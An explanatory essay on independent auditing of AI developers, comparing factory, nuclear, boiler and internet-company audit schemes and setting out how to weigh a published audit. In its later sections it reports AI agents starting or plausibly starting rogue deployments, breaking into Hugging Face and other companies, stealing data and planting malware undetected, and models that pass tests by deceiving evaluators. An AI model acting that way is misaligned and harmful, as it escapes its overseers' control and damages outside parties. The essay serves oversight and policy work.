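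RINA, the Italian firm that issued the certificate, says the factory met the standard when RINA audited it about two months before the fire, but no longer met it when the fire broke out. Someone could have locked a door or blocked a staircase in that time, but a shortage of fire exits seldom develops so quickly. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of arson, but arson would not explain why the building was so hard to leave.

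RINA's account also means that the evidence was over a month old when RINA issued the certificate. An AI auditor should print the date of its most recent evidence beside the date of the report.

The certificate may have made the factory more dangerous. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* argues that the certificate left the owners and their main customer, the German retailer KiK, with no incentive to improve safety. The owners' lawyer later cited the certificate in their defence, according to an article archived by News Sniffer. KiK eventually agreed to pay more than $5 million to survivors and the families of the dead. In 2018, campaigners filed a complaint against RINA in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for companies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against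 auditor RINA* (2018). The office that handles such complaints can only mediate, so it cannot order compensation.

### What factory auditors report

Karachi was one case, but researchers have also studied factory audits in bulk. For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one auditing company had carried out in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations in four situations:

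- someone on the team had audited the factory before
- the team had less training or experience
- all the team members were men
- the supplier paid for the audit, rather than the brand that bought from it

The effect of payment fits the Gujarat experiment, but the effect of all-male teams is harder to explain. Women make up most of the workforce in many clothing factories and may speak more freely to other women, but audit records cannot show whether they do. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the study also did not assign auditors at random, so the company might, for example, have sent its best-trained auditors to the factories it expected to be worst.

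The finding on repeat visits creates a problem for AI auditors, who need months to learn a developer's systems. Replacing the whole team each year would waste much of its access, but auditors who never rotate may stop noticing problems. A reasonable compromise is to replace half the team each year and let a newcomer choose which records to sample.

Locke, Qin and Brause (2006), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, used Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries to study whether audits improve factories. Nike had spent heavily on monitoring, but conditions at almost 80% of its suppliers had stayed the same or got worse. The published version covers 1998 to 2005 and reports better results where monitoring came with help in scheduling work and improving quality.

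One reason audits fail to fix problems is that they record symptoms rather than causes. If a brand changes an order at the last minute, the factory makes its staff work illegal overtime to finish on time. An auditor can report the overtime every year without changing how the brand places its orders. Likewise, an AI developer may keep skipping safety tests because its release schedule leaves no time for them, in which case a recommendation to run the tests will probably fail unless it also addresses the schedule.

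Audit scores can also hide large differences. Richard Locke and Monica Romis compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had similar scores. Workers at one earned more and had more say over their overtime.

Brands have not rewarded good results much either. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay?* studied about 2,000 exporters in 36 countries and found that a factory's orders rose by about 4% on average when it came into compliance. For a factory with $1 million in orders, that is about $40,000 in extra sales, and much less in profit. The Bangladesh Accord gave factories a stronger incentive by requiring brands to stop buying from those that refused to make repairs.

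In *Codes in Context* (2015), Toffel, Short and Melissa Ouellet found that factories followed brands' codes of conduct more closely in countries with strict labour laws and a free press. Private audits therefore seem to work best where workers and journalists have other ways to expose a bad employer.

### The Global Network Initiative

The closest precedent for a non-binding review of a technology company's due diligence is the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with campaigners, academics and investors, after critics in Congress and elsewhere attacked American internet companies for helping China censor and identify dissidents. Member companies promise to protect privacy and free expression when governments demand user data or the removal of content, and they accept an outside assessment every two to three years.

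Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. The company picks an assessor from a list that GNI has accredited, and agrees the fee.
2. GNI's other members suggest past cases to examine, such as a government's demand for a user's messages. The company and the assessor choose about eight, and the report must explain why it left out any case that the members suggested.
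3. The assessor reads internal documents, interviews staff, and checks both the company's procedures and how it applied them in the chosen cases.
4. The company reviews the draft twice. It can correct errors and remove confidential information.
5. A group of GNI members questions the assessor and the company. GNI's board then votes on whether the company passes.

The part most worth copying is that outsiders help choose the cases. Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) reports that 68 of the 88 cases in the 2021–22 round were chosen in response to suggestions from members outside the companies. But eight cases per company is very few when a company may receive thousands of government requests, and GNI does not judge whether the company handled any particular case well.

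The procedure also favours the company by letting it write the first draft of most of the report, which the assessor then verifies. This saves time, but an assessor who starts from the company's account is more likely to miss what it omits, so AI auditors should write their own drafts. AI auditing could still adopt GNI's idea of an accredited list, since Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with separate endorsements for different specialities.

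#### What "good faith" means

GNI's board decides whether each company is making a good-faith effort to carry out GNI's principles "with improvement over time", rather than giving the company a score. GNI prefers this because technology and government demands keep changing, so a score would soon be out of date.

The standard is flexible, but readers cannot use it to judge how well a company protects its users. A company that challenges 10% of improper government demands one year and 20% the next has clearly improved, while one that challenges 90% both years might have to explain why it has not. Two boards could also disagree about what counts as good faith, so the standard does poorly on the accountants' test of reliability. In its first four rounds, GNI's board passed every company it assessed, including all five in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative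 Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*, so customers could not use the results to choose between them.

Some voters also have a reason to be lenient, because the same board will later review their own companies. In the 2021–22 round, 10 of the 22 board members came from companies. The company under review leaves the room for the vote, but representatives of other companies stay.

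A company that has a serious problem must write a plan to fix it, with deadlines and ways to measure success. If it does not follow through, the Global Network Initiative's *Accountability, Policy & Learning Framework* allows the board to place it under special review for 120 days or longer. A company that rejects a recommendation must explain why to the members who reviewed it, which is a private version of "comply or explain". But a company can also leave, and Vodafone's *Respecting human rights* refers to its "previous membership".

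#### Secrecy and the EFF's departure

The assessor's full report stays confidential unless the board agrees to publish it. GNI publishes a summary and the board's verdict, and a company can keep any non-public information it has shared out of them. Each company then tells the public about its result in whatever form it likes.

Companies can also withhold evidence from assessors to protect trade secrets, legal advice or users' privacy, or because the law forbids disclosure. The assessor must report any refusal that materially affected the work. In the 2021–22 round, all the assessors said they had seen enough evidence. When they could not get a copy of a document, they sometimes read it on an employee's screen or interviewed senior managers instead.

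The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had helped to write GNI's principles, resigned from GNI in October 2013 because it no longer trusted these assessments. Edward Snowden's leaks had shown that the US National Security Agency was secretly collecting data from internet companies. EFF argued that the government had barred companies from sharing crucial information, and that no audit, "no matter how independent", would uncover secret government interference. It did not accuse the assessors of carelessness or bias.

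An assessor can report that a company refused to answer, but a company under a secrecy order may not be allowed to say that it is withholding anything. AI auditors could meet the same problem at a developer that does classified work for a government. They should ask the developer to list the areas in which the law could prevent it from answering fully, whether or not it is withholding anything there. They can then exclude those areas from their conclusions, which would keep readers from assuming that the auditors had found nothing wrong in them, without revealing the secret.

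#### The 2025 assessments

Six members completed assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African telecoms company MTN, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes a recommendation that Zoom create a human rights team under a senior manager, which all 11 companies in the 2021–22 round already had. Another was that MTN simplify its digital rights guide so that local staff without expertise can use it. A later assessor can easily check whether the companies followed these practical suggestions.

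The results were slow to appear, however. The 2025 assessments covered conduct no later than June of that year, so the newest evidence was 16 months old when GNI published its account in November 2026 (Anjum 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*).

Some evidence suggests that the process helps companies prepare for regulation. Anjum reports that Google built its compliance with the European Union's Digital Services Act into risk procedures that GNI's principles had influenced. Anjum works for GNI, and GNI's reports do not compare members with similar companies that never joined, so it is hard to tell how much GNI changed its members' behaviour. But the example gives AI developers a practical reason to accept voluntary audits before a law requires them.

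### Boilers and electrical goods

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, Germany, killing one person and injuring several others. Koivula and Tlaie write that a qualified technician could have found the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 local businessmen responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the organisations now known as TÜV, which inspect cars, lifts and many other machines.

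The owners had good reason to want strict inspectors, because an explosion could destroy their factories. An association that also insured boilers lost money if it missed a fault. In the 1870s Prussia began to accept the associations' inspections in place of its own, so owners who joined avoided government inspections.

Koivula and Tlaie recommend the TÜV as a model for AI, and its incentives are attractive. But the boilers it inspected were much easier to check than AI models are. An engineer could fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its normal level and see whether it leaked. No comparable test can show that an AI model is safe. An exploding boiler also hurt its owner, whereas an AI developer can cause serious harm to people far away and keep operating.

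Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when electric lighting was new and caused many fires. Fire insurers paid for the laboratory to test electrical equipment. Manufacturers later paid for the tests, so UL has the same conflict of interest as other auditors who depend on fees. UL reduces this conflict by publishing its standards, which are often specific enough for another laboratory to repeat the test, and by sending inspectors to factories unannounced to check that products on the production line still match the sample that passed.

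An AI auditor could likewise check without warning whether the deployed model matches the one it audited. Insurers created the UL scheme without a law, but local governments helped sustain it. UL's label became more valuable as American cities wrote electrical safety into their building codes and local inspectors looked for the label.

### Peer review at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other American reactors feared that one more accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

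INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other companies' plants, to observe a plant for about two weeks. It grades the plant, reports privately to the chief executive, and discusses the grades at a meeting of chief executives from across the industry. A chief executive whose plant is near the bottom has to face colleagues who know that their own companies could suffer for that plant's mistakes. The reports also influence whether insurers will cover a reactor and at what price (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

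INPO's record is good. A year after the accident, American reactors were running about 60% of the time, but by 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Running time is a rough measure of safety, since a well-maintained plant has fewer emergency shutdowns. But the improvement was not all due to INPO, because the government had also tightened its rules after 1979 and competition in electricity markets gave owners another reason to keep their plants running. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had caught.

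#### How much INPO needed the regulator

According to Claims Journal, INPO works because of chief executives' involvement and tough private reviews, not because of federal authority or public embarrassment. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO's early years, reached a different conclusion. His most telling case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company a scathing report on its management, and top executives left soon afterwards.

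The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO could find a problem on its own but needed the regulator when an owner refused to fix it. Most owners presumably complied earlier, partly because they knew the NRC could close their plants. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

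The regulator also depends on INPO. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC leaves much of the training oversight to INPO, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. Cutting inspections would be risky if the safety culture depends partly on them.

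New nuclear companies are testing whether they can stay out of INPO. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers question anything that does not directly contribute to profit. A new AI developer could easily reason the same way, even if all its established rivals had accepted audits.

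AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one disaster could bring strict laws for all of them. But most reactor owners in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and would probably not let a rival's engineers watch them work for two weeks. An independent auditor could inspect the companies instead and present a comparison of them at a private meeting of their chief executives. Companies might accept this more easily than the public comparisons that METR avoided in its pilot. The public would still need its own report, because the meeting would be private.

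### Conditions for success

The table classes the German boiler associations, UL and INPO as successes, and the Karachi certificate and Nike's monitoring without extra help as failures. GNI is in neither group because there is too little evidence of what it changed. There are too few cases to prove which condition mattered most.

| Condition | In the schemes that worked | In the schemes that failed | Do AI audits meet it? |
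|---|---|---|---|
| A bad result soon costs the company money | Owners could lose insurance or pay more for it; products without a label lost buyers | Brands rewarded good factories only slightly | Rarely: some insurers use audits to price cover for AI agents, but not yet for frontier developers |
| Those behind the inspections lose if they miss a danger | Insurers paid claims; reactor owners feared for the whole industry | The certifier and the brands were far from the danger | Barely: an auditor mainly risks its reputation |
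| Experts see the system at work and return to check it | INPO's teams watched plants operate; UL revisited factories unannounced | Two inspectors passed the Karachi factory, and conditions may have changed afterwards | Partly: METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, but most access is narrower or shorter |
| Someone helps to fix the causes | INPO spread good practice between plants | Nike's monitoring alone did not change how factories planned their work | Partly: OpenAI improved its gpt-oss tests on METR's advice |
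| The people in charge hear the results directly | Boiler owners ran the associations; INPO reports to chief executives | Audits often stayed with staff who did not place the orders | Partly: the White House Accord calls for board committees that receive auditors' reports |
| A public authority can act if the company refuses | Prussian inspectors, local building inspectors and the NRC | Often weak, as in Karachi | Partly in the European Union; in the United States only through general laws, such as those on consumer protection |

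## How much to trust a finished audit

Most of the people an AI system could harm will have to decide how much to trust an audit of its developer using only the published report. So will most customers, journalists and legislators.

### Seven questions for a published report

1. What did the auditor examine, and what did it leave out? Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want each finding to apply only within a stated boundary. The boundary covers the version of the system, the tools connected to it, its permitted uses and anything the auditor excluded. If the auditor names only a company or a family of models, readers can't tell what passed.
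2. Who set the scope? A test plan dated before the work began is a good sign, especially if the auditor reports planned tests separately from later additions.
3. What did the developer refuse or redact? Readers should treat whatever the auditor could not assess as unproven. A report with no refusals could mean full access or an auditor who asked for little, so it helps to see the list of requests.
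4. Who paid? The answer should include free use of models and any other work the auditor does for the developer.
5. Who could stop publication? If the auditor doesn't say, it is safest to assume that the developer could.
6. What became of earlier recommendations? The auditor's verdicts count for more than the developer's. An urgent item that stays open in two successive reports is a bad sign, whatever the new findings are.
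7. When does the conclusion expire? The date of the last evidence matters more than the date of publication. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading developers' releases at about two months, so evidence from six months ago may describe a model three releases old. METR's two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, for example, each give the date of the version they cover.

California will require auditors to answer some of these questions. AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, covers audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. Audit reports must describe the scope, results, limitations and fixes for any deficiencies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Mondaq's list does not include who paid for the audit or who could have stopped its publication, so readers may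 still have to ask.

### What a favourable report is worth

The answers help a reader judge how easily a developer with poor safeguards could have obtained a favourable report. The reader can then turn that judgement into a level of confidence using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief given new evidence.

Suppose a reader starts out 70% confident that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Picture 100 such developers, of which 70 have adequate safeguards and 30 do not. If adequate safeguards pass an audit 95% of the time, they earn 66.5 favourable reports on average. If inadequate ones pass 60% of the time, they earn another 18. The reader's confidence after a favourable report is the share of favourable reports that are deserved:

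66.5 ÷ (66.5 + 18) ≈ 79%

A stricter auditor who passes only 20% of inadequate safeguards gives out 6 undeserved reports instead of 18:

66.5 ÷ (66.5 + 6) ≈ 92%

| Chance that inadequate safeguards pass | Confidence after a favourable report | Confidence after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 13% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 88% | 72% | 49% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% |

The 88% comes from Gujarat's old pollution audits. Auditors there passed 93% of plants on boiler smoke, although re-checks suggested that only 41% met the limit. So at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, or 88%, must have passed. A favourable report from auditors like these would raise the reader's confidence by only two percentage points.

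How often the auditor passes good developers matters much less. If adequate safeguards passed 85% of the time instead of 95%, the strict auditor's favourable report would still leave the reader 91% confident. The reader's initial confidence matters a lot. A sceptic who was 30% confident before reading a favourable report would be 67% confident if it came from the strict auditor and 40% if it came from the lenient one.

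#### When unfavourable reports stay secret

If a developer has one audit and would have hidden a bad result, a favourable report should still leave the reader 79% confident that the safeguards are adequate if the audit was lenient, or 92% if it was strict, because hiding failures does not change how often poor safeguards pass. But secrecy lets the developer try again. If it hires three strict auditors whose mistakes are unrelated and publishes only the best report, inadequate safeguards have a 49% chance of passing at least once, and the reader's confidence should be 83%, not 92%. With five auditors it should be 78%, slightly less than after a single lenient audit. A reader who doesn't know how many auditors the developer hired can't make this correction.

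Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the auditor. An auditor who fails most bad developers and one who passes everybody will both have only favourable reports on their public record. Readers of such a record should use the more pessimistic rows of the table.

Nobody has measured these pass rates for AI audits, and they could get worse over time. Apollo Research warns in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that the models that pass every test may include those that are best at deception. One way to measure the rates would be to plant known faults and publish the share that auditors find. Kalkar and colleagues propose testing individual evaluators in a similar way, by mixing simulated cases into their routine work.

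### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR published an unusually frank statement of limits with its report on the four-company pilot, so readers can answer most of the seven questions.

| Question | Answer for METR's report |
|---|---|
| Examined and left out | Whether AI agents inside four companies could start a rogue deployment; not misuse by customers |
| Scope | METR designed the process, partly to preserve its relations with the companies |
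| Redactions | METR noted them only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Payment | No fee, but METR accepts free use of companies' models |
| Stopping publication | No company could veto the report, but each could have left silently |
| Earlier recommendations | None, because this was the first report of its kind |
| Expiry | The assessment window closed on 16 March 2026 |

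METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

The audit's alarming findings deserve more trust than its reassuring ones. Every pressure METR admits to pushed towards a milder report, for example by leading it to leave out some unflattering claims. An auditor under that kind of pressure has little reason to invent a danger. The reassuring findings depend more on what the companies chose to share and on METR's judgement of which redactions were important.

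The reassuring half was also the first to go out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and in July, four months after the window closed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As of December 2026, the report is no longer good evidence that a company's current agents are easy to contain.

METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". This admission is not a good reason to trust METR less than other auditors, because an auditor who lists no limits may not have disclosed them.

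### False comfort and delay

Scholl fears that audits will make people feel safer than they are. In the calculation above, about one in five of the lenient auditor's favourable reports goes to a developer with inadequate safeguards, compared with one in twelve of the strict auditor's. An undeserved report does harm when someone relaxes because of it, for example when a hospital stops having staff check a model's advice.

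Apollo Research, itself an auditor, also warned that developers might use audits as cover, do less safety work themselves and blame the auditor after an accident. It wrote that there would be "not much point in doing audits" if the recommendations did not lead to safer systems, and argued that regulators, acting on auditors' recommendations, should eventually be able to enforce safety standards.

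Apollo still expected audits to do much more good than harm if auditors described their results carefully and improved their methods. It has since accepted voluntary work at OpenAI. But careful wording helps only the people who read it, and a developer's advertisement may reach far more people than the auditor's list of the audit's limitations.

Voluntary audits could also delay regulation by giving legislators a reason to wait, though the events of 2026 do not support a strong version of this claim. As voluntary audits expanded that year, Illinois made audits compulsory from 2028 and California passed two laws on auditors. OpenAI backed both Californian laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the state laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Still, neither Californian law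 requires developers to have an audit, and there is no way to check whether legislators would have gone further if the companies had not already been inviting auditors in.

### Building methods, staff and norms

Brundage and colleagues reply to such objections that learning how to audit cannot wait for a law. They want the leading companies to host trials of audits at the two highest assurance levels now, so that auditors can use those methods when the need arises. If a law demanded such audits before anyone knew how to do them, the result would be either refusals or meaningless certificates.

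METR makes a similar case from experience. Its pilot had no established template, and METR considers it a step towards a process that other auditors could repeat, with clearer rules on what companies must disclose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start hosting outside staff immediately and let them examine at least the alignment of the developer's models, the monitoring of its internal agents, and the agents' permissions and security controls.

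Voluntary work shows signs of carrying over into law. According to Mondaq, California must let auditors reuse earlier reports that met substantially similar requirements, after a check for gaps. On 18 September, days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in outside evaluators, Newsom ordered officials to study whether the state should place verifiers inside AI companies.

Bad habits can carry over too. Kalkar and colleagues warn that as evaluating developers on their own terms becomes more normal, auditors will concentrate more on questions that suit developers. The small pool of qualified evaluators also overlaps heavily with the companies' own employees and contractors, and many share the same ideas about which risks matter. Auditors accepted terms like silent exit partly because they had little bargaining power, so legislators should copy their technical methods more readily than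 their contracts.

### Licensed verification organisations

One proposal would give audits some public authority without creating a large government inspectorate. The government would set the safety results it wants and license private independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to check whether developers achieve those results.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue for IVOs with an example of what voluntary disclosure can miss. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, stealing data from one and planting malware in another. Nobody had detected this at the time, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

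Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that turned the idea into model legislation. Fortune (2026) reported that Fathom also helps to fund Brundage's institute, so Freedman and Brundage are not entirely independent of each other in this debate.

California now has the beginnings of such a scheme. Newsom signed a version of SB 813, the state's bill on IVOs, together with AB 1405, although AI Frontiers had reported that SB 813 failed. Organisations can apply for IVO status, and the state must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. An audit under the law does not fully protect a developer from lawsuits, because it is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the developer's model caused harm.

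Critics doubt that a licence would make verifiers strict. Scholl points out that governments had certified the credit rating agencies too. He adds that an earlier version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, let private regulators impose penalties on developers. Fathom's version does not, so a verifier can punish a developer only by refusing to certify it, and may lose the client by doing so. Under licensing alone, developers would also still pay the verifiers that audit them.

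Fathom's main answer is that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable in practice. That could work for common failures, such as stolen customer data. The threat is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years. Fathom (2026) also concedes that the FRONTIER Act should give the government more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This is close to Apollo's argument that someone must be able to act on what auditors find.

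Kalkar and colleagues would keep the licences but change almost all the arrangements around them. Like Koivula and Tlaie, they want a common fund to choose and pay the verifier, but they would legally require companies to contribute to it. Verifiers would compete by submitting evaluation plans, and the fund's administrator would compare prices only among plans that met the technical requirements. This competition partly answers Scholl's objection that auditors assigned at random would have no reason to improve. A neutral arbitrator could order a company to hand over evidence.

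They also want IVOs to examine everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. For example, a model might need a check when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when the employer uses it to draft emails. Two of them organise a project that develops tests of everyday use, so they have a stake in this wider role. Many of the bodies in their plan do not exist yet, which is a more serious difficulty.

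Their plan includes an oversight body that would re-examine some of each verifier's work, including a random selection. If it published the share of each verifier's favourable findings that it overturned, readers could tell how strict that verifier was. With the 70% starting point used earlier, an overturn rate near 8% would match the strict auditor, and a rate near 21% would match the lenient one.
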